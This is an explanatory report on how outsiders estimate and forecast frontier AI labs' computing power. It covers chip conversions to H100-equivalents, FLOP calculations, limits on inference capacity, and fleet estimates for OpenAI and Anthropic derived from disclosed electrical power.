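# Estimating and forecasting the computing power of frontier AI labs

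## What a frontier lab uses computing power for

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of a larger company, that builds AI models close to the limit of what is currently possible. The labs train and run these models on large fleets of specialised chips, whose computing power is known in the industry as "compute". Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Its dataset *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers the five developers that probably had the most compute in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of the Grok models). These companies seldom disclose how many chips they have or how they divide them, so outsiders estimate the figures from electricity, spending, chip sales and buildings, and then project them forward.

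### Chips, FLOP and FLOP/s

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is almost all the work an AI model requires. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. One chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, roughly as much as a microwave oven, and Nvidia's 2022 flagship, the H100, launched at $34,000, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Frontier work takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, wired together in data centres.

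Computing is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A total in FLOP measures an amount of computing, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. The H100's peak speed is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI lists the training of Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Running at the 16-bit peak, a single H100 would need about 16,000 years to do that much computing, and 100,000 of them would need 59 days. Real workloads achieve only part of the peak, a share known as utilisation. At 30% utilisation, the 100,000 H100s would need more than six months.

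A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To set them during training, chips process text as word fragments called tokens, compare the model's prediction of each token with the real one, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Inference means running the trained model, which reads a question and produces an answer token by token. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, training uses about three times as much compute per token as inference, because each training step also works backwards through the model to calculate how every parameter should change. But inference continues after training ends, for as long as anyone uses the model.

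### The uses that compete for chips

Researchers developing a new model first test changes to its design, data or training method on small models, where a test takes little computing power. They repeat the promising tests at larger sizes to see whether the gains hold up. Before committing to a large run, a lab carries out trial runs, called derisking runs, to find problems that might make the large run fail. Meanwhile, other chips run existing models to produce synthetic data, such as worked solutions to problems, for training the next model.

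The lab then pretrains the model in a long run over trillions of tokens, which teaches it to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts tasks such as mathematical problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Generating the attempts uses much of the compute in this stage. During and after training, the lab also evaluates the model's abilities and safety. Labs never release or announce some of the models they train.

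Customers use a released model through chat products and through interfaces that other companies build on. The lab's own staff also use it to write code, run experiments and analyse results. All of this can draw on the same chips, so chip time used to serve customers is not available for experiments.

A lab's compute is better divided into research compute and customer inference than into training and inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, object that the latter, more popular division leaves out most of what happens before a model is released. Research compute is everything a lab uses for research and development: experiments, trial runs, data generation, evaluation, unreleased models, and the final training run, which produces the released model. Experiment compute is research compute minus the final training runs. Use by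 staff doesn't fit neatly into either category. An engineer who has a model write training code is doing research, but a chatbot for the payroll department is an ordinary business cost.

The word "inference" is ambiguous. Synthetic data generation, reinforcement learning and evaluation all consist largely or partly of running trained models, so they count as inference in the technical sense but as research in the accounts. An executive who says that half of a lab's compute goes to inference could be including this work or leaving it out. The labs' accounting categories can be just as unclear. Reports on OpenAI's finances for 2024 separated "training" compute from "research" compute, and Epoch AI added the two together because nobody outside the company knew where it had drawn the line.

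Comparing only final training runs can make a lab seem to be scaling down when it is using more compute for development overall. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, took less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5. Its development as a whole probably took more, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

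### Chips owned, chips used and chips in one run

The number of chips a lab owns, the number it rents and the number it uses for a training run can differ widely, though news reports often treat them as one figure. In 2024, OpenAI owned no significant number of AI chips. Its rented fleet grew that year from about 100,000 to just under 400,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses a mixed fleet as the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-4.5, which probably lasted from about May to September, used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s.

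The middle figure, the compute a lab can use, is the one that matters for most questions about AI progress. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates for the end of 2025.

| Lab | Where its chips come from | Compute it could use, million H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented from cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
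| Google DeepMind | A share of Google's fleet | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | A share of Meta's fleet, plus some rented chips | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI | Mostly its own data centres in Memphis | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. Counting the chips owned would have given a very different picture. Google owned around five million H100-equivalents at the time, about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes chips rented to other firms, such as Anthropic, and chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. DeepMind shares the other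 half with advertising, recommendations and the rest of the company. It is similarly hard to tell how much of Meta's compute its lab uses. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and in mid-2025 third parties guessed that half of its compute went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. The intervals for both labs are wide because outsiders have to guess how Google and Meta divide their compute, which only the companies themselves know.

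One lab can also use another's compute without any chips changing owner. SpaceX said in its share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II site and had agreed to give Anthropic access to capacity across both Colossus sites. Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. Attributing every chip in Memphis to SpaceXAI would therefore have been roughly right in December 2025 but badly wrong six months later.

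Anthropic has since begun to move away from pure renting. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners secure the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment from them for $125.2 billion over five years. This gives Anthropic more control over the machines, though it still does not own them.

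It is sometimes unclear whether compute counts as "compute a lab can use". Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their own cloud platforms, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. Anthropic pays for the chips used for this and books all the revenue, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for them and booked only 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) follows the companies' own treatment, counting this compute for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, and estimates the effect of this choice at 10 to 25% of a lab's total. A decent argument for leaving it out in both cases is that a lab may be unable to move those chips to research.

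### Why people forecast these figures

Compute is one of the main inputs to AI progress. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Models trained on more compute tend to score better on tests, so Epoch AI treats training compute as a useful proxy for capability, though GPT-5 showed that the proxy is loose. Labs with fewer chips can also partly make up for the shortage with efficiency. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* still describes a shortage of compute as a severe handicap, because it limits a lab's experiments, the size of its models and the number of users it can serve.

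Governments have a more direct interest, because some of them set compute thresholds in law. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute to identify models that pose "systemic risks". If OpenAI could have run one training job on its entire late-2025 fleet, at 30% utilisation, it would have passed that threshold in under six hours. A threshold that once covered a handful of models will therefore cover a great many unless legislators raise it, and they need forecasts to know by how much. Legislators also need to specify which compute counts. Denain and Wu point out that people who discuss thresholds often consider only the final training run, which is the smaller part of the compute a lab uses to develop a model.

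Estimates of experiment compute also matter for forecasting how fast AI could automate AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI systems improve their successors. Even if a lab could run the equivalent of a hundred thousand capable researchers, it would still need chips to test their ideas. If progress depends mainly on the number of large experiments, a fixed stock of compute would limit how much the automated researchers could achieve. But if better judgement about which experiments to run can substitute for quantity, progress could speed up a great deal on the same chips. People on either side of this question expect different rates of progress over the next few years, and both need an estimate of experiment compute to quantify their view. This is one reason why AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement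 to a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, projects who will use the world's chips as well as who will own them.

### The kinds of evidence

No source shows a lab's usable compute directly. Each one records something nearby, and the estimator has to supply the rest.

OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The number of chips this power supports depends on the type of chip. No other frontier lab has released such a series. The nearest equivalent for Anthropic is a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which deserves some suspicion because it is a competitor's estimate.

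Spending records show dollars, which an estimator converts into chips by assuming a rental price. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A prospectus can also show what the money was for, which power figures cannot. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) uses the company's prospectus to report that it spent more on compute for research than for customers in the first half of 2026.

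Chip sales give the world total, which is a ceiling on what all the labs together can have. Sales estimates rely on the revenues and shipment figures of Nvidia and the other chip designers, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that these companies do not consistently disclose exact numbers. Sales also don't show which lab will use a chip or whether it is running yet, because installation takes weeks or months.

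Satellite images and building permits show how big a data centre is, how much power it is likely to draw and when construction will finish, often well before any chips are running. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes them as a valuable early signal for this reason. However, they do not show who will use the site. Amazon's campus in Indiana held around 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and press reports widely agree that Amazon built it for Anthropic. At least one industry analyst believes that another large Amazon site, in Mississippi, is also for Anthropic, which is likely but cannot be confirmed from satellite images.

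## Converting chips into H100-equivalents and FLOP per month

The chips in the labs' fleets differ so much in speed that a simple count is a poor measure of computing power. One Nvidia GB200 can do nearly four times as much arithmetic per second as one Amazon Trainium2. Estimators therefore convert the count of each type of chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) and add up the results. They then convert the total into FLOP so that they can compare a fleet with the training runs it could carry out.

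### Defining the H100-equivalent

Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed on dense 8-bit operations by the H100's, and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak speed ÷ 1,979 trillion operations per second)

For chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed. The speeds come from manufacturers' datasheets, which Epoch AI collects in *Machine learning hardware*, so the conversion needs no measurements.

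"Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia's chips can skip half of them when a model's parameters contain zeros in a certain pattern, and Nvidia's datasheets often list the resulting doubled speed. The H100's datasheet does this, listing 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 16-bit numbers. The dense speeds are half of these, so 1,979 trillion is the dense 8-bit speed but is easily mistaken for the dense 16-bit speed, which is about 990 trillion.

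Three chips that matter for the frontier labs convert as follows:

- Amazon's Trainium2: 1,299 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.66 H100e
- Google's TPUv7: 4,614 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 2.3 H100e
- Nvidia's GB200: 5,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 2.5 H100e

The 700,000 or so Trainium2 chips at Amazon's Indiana campus thus come to about 460,000 H100e. A million TPUv7s would come to 2.3 million.

Estimators also have to be careful about what counts as one chip. Nvidia's GB200 is a module that joins two GPUs to an ordinary processor, and the figure of 2.5 is for one GPU. Each GPU, which belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, consists of two pieces of silicon called dies. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, he was counting dies, as Epoch AI points out, and the number of GPUs was three million. Multiplying six million by 2.5 would have overstated the total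 by 7.5 million H100e.

Chip counts can also understate growth in computing power. The chip designer Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates their computing power at 2 million H100e, or 2.5 per chip. Shipments rose about 65% from the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because the average chip was about a fifth faster.

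### From H100-equivalents to FLOP

The amount of computing a fleet does over a period is:

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Take one million H100s for a 30-day month, which has 2.592 million seconds. With 16-bit numbers, each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. If the chips achieve 40% of this, the result is:

1,000,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁷ FLOP

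That is about twice the computing used to train Grok 4. The result depends heavily on the assumed precision and utilisation. With other values, the same calculation gives the following amounts.

| Utilisation | FLOP per month at 16-bit precision | FLOP per month at 8-bit precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.51 × 10²⁷ | 1.03 × 10²⁷ |
| 30% | 0.77 × 10²⁷ | 1.54 × 10²⁷ |
| 40% | 1.03 × 10²⁷ | 2.05 × 10²⁷ |
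| 50% | 1.28 × 10²⁷ | 2.56 × 10²⁷ |

Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Well-optimised training runs typically achieve 35 to 50% of the peak, and less careful ones as little as 10 to 20%. Engineers usually measure utilisation within a run, so an estimate for a whole fleet over a month should also allow for broken machines and gaps between jobs. If runs achieve 40% but the chips are busy only 85% of the time, the utilisation in the formula should be 34%.

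The most common error is mixing precisions. Suppose an estimator starts with a fleet of one million H100e. Because the unit is based on 8-bit speed, she multiplies by 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, but she then applies a utilisation of 40% that engineers measured against the 16-bit peak. She gets 2.05 × 10²⁷ FLOP per month, twice the true amount. The same real speed is 40% of the 16-bit peak or 20% of the 8-bit peak, and either percentage works if she applies it to the matching peak. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months, so an error of a factor of two is equivalent to about nine months of growth.

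For training at 16-bit precision, the safe method is to multiply H100e by 989 trillion. This works for mixed fleets because Trainium2, TPUv7 and GB200 chips, like the H100, run almost exactly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Some developers now train partly with 8-bit numbers, and for them the true amount lies between the two columns. It falls short of the right-hand column because some steps still need higher precision and the links between chips do not double in speed.

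### GPT-4-sized runs per month

A quantity like 10²⁷ FLOP is easier to picture as a multiple of a known training run. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) measured the capacity of single data centres in GPT-4-sized training runs, using 16-bit speeds to match GPT-4's training. In December 2025 the largest site, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, could do 23 such runs a month, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that OpenAI took to train GPT-4.

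Lee expected Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, to more than double these numbers by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin to reach over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027. Lee was at least right about which site would lead, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Fairwater would need 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month for 225 runs. At 40% utilisation, that would take 4.4 million H100s, two and a half times OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

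A month at Fairwater Atlanta provides enough compute for 23 GPT-4 training runs, or slightly less than one Grok 4 run. Counting in GPT-4 runs is more useful for thinking about experiments, since no lab needs to train the same model 23 times. A lab that wants to know whether a new training method still works at GPT-4's scale could test 23 variants in a month at this one site, or 230 at a tenth of the scale. In 2023, one test at GPT-4's scale would have taken OpenAI as long as training GPT-4.

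### What peak speed leaves out

The main objection to the H100e is that something other than arithmetic speed often limits a chip, especially in inference. To generate a token, a chip reads the model's parameters from memory and performs only two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. In one second, an H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes and perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations, or about 590 operations per byte. If each parameter takes one byte, the chip has to generate tokens for about 295 conversations at once, using each parameter it reads for all of them, before arithmetic becomes the limit. With far fewer conversations, most of its arithmetic units sit idle. Arithmetic is more often the limit when the chip reads a prompt, because it can process all the prompt's tokens together.

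Serving hundreds of conversations at once also takes up memory. For each one, the chip keeps a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far to avoid recalculating them at every step. AI agents build up especially large caches because they work through long tasks in many steps. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis describes how long conversations fill the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor, so operators have to move caches to slower memory or disks and back. They also have to send each conversation to a machine that already holds its cache, or copy the cache between machines. The balance between arithmetic and memory varies a great deal with the agent's task and the model's design, according to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), so replacing peak speed with another single specification would not solve the problem.

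Measured by memory, the same chips convert quite differently. These ratios use the manufacturers' specifications, with the H100 as 1.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (the H100e) | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 0.66 | 1.2 | 0.87 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| TPUv7 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100e, even though its memory is larger and faster. The extra memory matters for running large models. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes, but one with eight H200s can hold the model and still have more than 400 gigabytes left for caches. Trainium2 also compares better with the H100 on memory than on speed, so a count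 in H100e may understate how many customers Anthropic can serve with its Amazon chips.

Links between chips can matter even more than memory. The B200, the GPU inside the GB200, comes either in ordinary eight-GPU servers or in racks that connect 72 GPUs so closely that they work almost as one machine. Peak speed per GPU is only 10% higher in the rack, but the measured difference can be much larger. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), by the venture capital firm Wing, quotes SemiAnalysis measurements for DeepSeek R1 of 941 tokens per second per GPU in the eight-GPU server and 4,130 in the rack. One reason is that each GPU in the rack stores a much smaller share of the model, which leaves more memory for caches and allows more simultaneous conversations.

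Inference speed also depends on software. According to Wing, AMD's MI355X generated 192 tokens per second with one model in February 2026, and the same chip generated 3,660 by May, after three changes to an open-source program for running models. No one could have predicted this increase from a datasheet. The February figure was presumably abnormally low because the software suited the chip badly, but it shows how misleading a single measurement of inference can be. A fleet's total in H100e at least stays the same when somebody rewrites a program.

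*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* goes further and argues that FLOP on different chip designs are different units of work. It cites FuriosaAI's RNGD chip, which works with larger blocks of arithmetic than a GPU and does more computation for each piece of data it fetches. This seems to be another point about memory, since a multiplication is the same on either chip. The argument is more persuasive against replacing FLOP with HBM bandwidth. That substitution assumes that the bottleneck is moving data from memory outside the processor, but some inference chips, such as those of Cerebras and Groq, keep the data on the processor.

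### Measuring inference capacity directly

One alternative is to test whole systems. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models and hardware, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and raises the number of simultaneous agents until the system can no longer respond fast enough. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that in Nvidia's first results, a GB300 supported 57.5 agents and an H200 supported 1.4. The ratio between them is 41, compared with 2.5 in H100-equivalents. Per megawatt, the ratio was 24.

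These ratios are probably near the upper end of what a buyer would see. Nvidia has an incentive to promote its newest product, and a test with a fixed response time puts older systems at a disadvantage. A system that is slightly too slow with two agents per chip scores below two, even if it could handle many more users who accept slower responses. But the differences in both memory columns in the table above are far too small to explain a 41-fold difference, so much of it must come from the 72-GPU rack, from software and from the GB300's fast 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks and the H100e does not count.

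Nobody can test every chip in the world this way, so estimates of total capacity need a formula. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed one called the Inference Performance Index, which rates chips for inference by their memory and their communication with other chips as well as by FLOP/s. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the index exists because inference performance can improve much more than raw speed does.

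In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applies the index to chip sales and finds that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents) grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The average H100e therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. A forecast of the number of agents based on H100e alone would have been more than 40% too low by the end of the year.

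Memory probably accounts for part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips grows by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, closer to the growth of the index than to that of 8-bit compute. This reverses the older pattern known as the memory wall. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, the arithmetic speed of chips doubled about every 2.3 years, while their memory capacity and bandwidth took about four years to double. Inference may not keep outgrowing arithmetic at the same rate, because part of the gain came from replacing eight-GPU servers with large racks, which a fleet can do only once.

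Another approach is to estimate chips' output in tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* calculates how many tokens per second the world's chips could produce. It models reading prompts and writing answers separately because they strain different parts of the chip. Epoch AI concluded that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

### How many agents the memory could support

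Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from memory instead of using H100e. They reason that the supply of HBM limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so they convert projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027 into a number of GB300-equivalents, then multiply by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model such as those behind the programming tools Claude Code and Codex.

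For frontier models, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a range of 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee, so these agents would supply the working hours of about 140 to 700 million people, compared with an estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the central estimate for the same hardware is 1.9 billion agents, which would supply the hours of 8 billion workers.

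The choice of model changes the answer by a factor of 11 to 58, far more than any plausible error in the number of chips. As Li and Bye acknowledge, hours are also a poor measure of work, because agents can be much faster than people and the quality of their work varies.

The estimate is also a ceiling because it assumes that all the hardware runs agents, with none left for training or experiments, and because delays in building data centres could keep some of the chips out of use well past 2027. When Li and Bye calculate potential revenue, they assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. At that share, the range for frontier models falls to between 7 and 34 million agents. Even that share would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices, by their main estimate, whereas the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it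 kept growing fivefold a year. Unless demand grows faster than it has so far or prices fall, many of these agents will go unused.

### When the H100-equivalent is good enough

H100e works best for training, where Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate. Training processes huge numbers of tokens together, so arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. This is true of pretraining and most experiments on it, but less so of reinforcement learning, because generating the model's attempts is a form of inference. H100e will become a less exact measure of labs' research compute if they devote more of it to reinforcement learning.

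The unit is also adequate for comparing labs' total compute at one date, because other errors are larger. Rating Trainium2 by memory bandwidth instead of speed would raise its value by about a third, but the 90% interval for Google DeepMind's compute spans a factor of 2.5, and a better unit would narrow it only slightly.

Estimates of serving capacity based on H100e, such as how many customers or automated researchers a lab could support, can be wrong by a factor of several. Better estimates require knowing which chips the lab has, how it connects them and which model it runs. The mix of chips is uncertain even for OpenAI, because its published figures are in gigawatts.

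## Estimates from disclosed electrical power

The figures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts (GW) for 2023, 2024 and 2025 come from *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief financial officer argues that revenue follows compute. Friar does not say whether they are averages or year-end figures. Epoch AI treats them as year-end figures, which is probably right, because Friar sets them beside annualised revenue, which is based on revenue at one point in the year. If 1.9 GW were instead the average for 2025, steady growth would have taken OpenAI to about 3.2 GW by December.

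### Watts per chip

Estimating the number of chips from electrical power requires a figure for watts per chip, and this is much higher than what the chip itself draws. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. It shares a server with seven others, plus ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards, and the whole server draws 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU. Epoch AI then multiplies by about 1.14 to allow for computing equipment outside the servers, such as network switches and storage, which brings the total to 1,453 watts per GPU. Dividing OpenAI's power by 700 watts instead would give about twice as many chips.

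The same steps for other Nvidia chips give the following values. The A100 is the H100's predecessor.

| Chip | Server power per GPU (W) | With overhead (W) | H100e per GPU | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 813 | 926 | 0.32 | 340 |
| H100 | 1,275 | 1,453 | 1.0 | 690 |
| GB200 | 1,833 | 2,090 | 2.5 | 1,210 |
| GB300 | 1,944 | 2,216 | 2.5 | 1,140 |

A megawatt of GB200s provides about three and a half times as much computing power as a megawatt of A100s. The GB300 provides slightly less per megawatt than the GB200 because it draws more power for the same number of H100e. OpenAI's 1.9 GW could run 1.3 million H100e if the fleet were all H100s, or 2.3 million if it were all GB200s, so the estimate depends on the age of the fleet.

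### OpenAI's fleet year by year

OpenAI has not published a list of its chips, so Epoch AI assumes that nearly all of them came from Nvidia and that the chips added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales at around that time. It applies the sales mix only to each year's additions because OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts and keeps the older chips.

The mix of chips has to be measured by power because newer chips draw more. In Epoch AI's example, suppose Nvidia sells a million H100s at 1,500 watts each and a million A100s at 1,000 watts each in the same year. H100s are half of the chips but 60% of the power, so if OpenAI added 100 megawatts (MW) that year, 60 MW went to H100s and 40 MW to A100s. Dividing each amount by the watts per chip gives the number of chips of each type.

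Epoch AI gives the results in the announcement of its explorer. The last column, calculated from the others, is the computing power gained per megawatt added.

| End of year | Disclosed power | Power added | Estimated fleet (H100e) | H100e per MW added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 200 MW (all years to 2023) | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400 MW | 386,000 | 710 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,300 MW | 1,743,000 | 1,040 |

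The value for 2023 lies between those of the A100 and the H100, as expected for a fleet that was changing from one to the other. Almost all the chips added in 2024 were Hopper chips, the generation of the H100 and H200. The value for 2024 is slightly above 690 because Epoch AI adjusts OpenAI's power figures upwards by a few percent.

The estimate for 2025 can be redone by splitting the 1,300 MW added that year between Hopper and Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's model has about three Hoppers for every two Blackwells in the fleet by the end of 2025, which means that roughly two-thirds of the added power, or 867 MW, went to Blackwells. At 1,210 H100e per megawatt, that is 1.05 million H100e. The other 433 MW, at 690 H100e per megawatt, adds 0.30 million. With the 386,000 from the year before, the total is 1.73 million, almost exactly Epoch AI's median.

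OpenAI's electrical power grew 9.5-fold in two years, while its computing power grew about 17-fold, so power alone would understate the growth in computing power by nearly half. The starting figure of 0.2 GW is rounded and could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, which means the true growth in computing power could be anywhere from 14-fold to 23-fold. Epoch AI tried to recover more digits by measuring the bars in OpenAI's published chart, but OpenAI had apparently drawn them from the rounded numbers.

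### How wrong the OpenAI estimate could be

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. To get it, Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range of values and repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. The table shows how much each input could shift the result by itself.

| Uncertain input | Epoch AI's range | Effect on the end-2025 estimate |
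|---|---|---|
| Rounding of the 1.9 GW | ±34 MW | ±2% |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own count | 0.90 to 1.20 times the stated figure | −13% to +15% |
| Computing equipment outside the servers | 1.00 to 1.35 times server power | +14% to −16% |
| Deployment lag | 0.5 to 2 quarters | +16% to −17% |
| Facility power instead of IT power (10% chance) | Power lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7 | −9% to −41% |

Deployment lag, the time between a chip's sale and its first use, affects this estimate only by changing the mix of chips. Nvidia began selling Blackwells around the end of 2024, so a longer lag means that more of OpenAI's 2025 additions were Hoppers. The possible error is limited, because the fleet would have been 1.28 million H100e if all 1,300 MW had gone to Hoppers and 1.96 million if all of it had gone to GB200s.

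Friar did not specify whether her figure in gigawatts referred to IT power or facility power, and this ambiguity could cause a larger error. IT power is the electricity drawn by computing equipment alone, whereas facility power also includes cooling, losses in power conversion and the rest of the building. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that Friar meant IT power, because the technology industry usually quotes IT power and because a facility power figure would imply a surprisingly low total for OpenAI of just over a million H100e.

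The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the total falls that low only with a PUE near 1.7, the highest in Epoch AI's range. With a PUE of about 1.37, the middle of the range, OpenAI would have had about 1.3 million H100e, which is not especially surprising. A better argument for IT power is that Epoch AI's separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending is 1.64 million H100e.

The Colossus sites in Memphis allow a rough test of the method, because SpaceX has disclosed both their power and most of their chip counts. According to Epoch AI, they had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells at Colossus 1 and about 220,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2 by around April 2026. At the watts per chip given above, these chips would draw about 0.83 GW, but SpaceX reported 1.0 GW for 31 March. SpaceX may have counted facility power or spare capacity, or Epoch AI's watts per chip may be too low. If OpenAI's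 reported power exceeds the calculated draw of its chips by the same ratio, its fleet at the end of 2025 was about 1.44 million H100e. This is only one comparison, with a round number and an uncertain date, but it suggests that the true figure is more likely below the median than above it.

The chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers could amount to as much as 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI thinks that the disclosed 1.9 GW probably excludes them. If so, adding them would bring the total to as much as 2.2 million H100e. If the 1.9 GW already includes them, the chips under OpenAI's control could come to as little as 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI's interval doesn't separately account for this uncertainty, so it is somewhat too narrow as an estimate of the compute OpenAI could assign to research. From 2026 there is less reason to count these chips as OpenAI's,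 because a renegotiation in April ended OpenAI's share of the revenue from them.

### Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts

The power figure for Anthropic, 1.4 GW in 2025, is an estimate by OpenAI. OpenAI included it alongside its own figures in a memo to its investors in spring 2026, according to Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

Nvidia's sales mix is no use for converting this, because Anthropic also rents Google's TPUs and a great many of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI divides the fleet into two parts:

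- **Trainium2**, about 52% of the power. A chip accounts for about 871 watts and 0.66 H100e, which gives 754 H100e per megawatt.
- **Nvidia chips and TPUs**, the other 48%. Epoch AI estimates 945 H100e per megawatt for the Nvidia chips and 1,009 for the TPUs, and uses the midpoint, 977.

The weighted average is about 860 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's electrical power is 1.38 GW, which gives 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Anthropic thus had almost three-quarters of OpenAI's electrical power but only about two-thirds of its computing power, because Trainium2 chips do less computing per watt than Blackwell chips.

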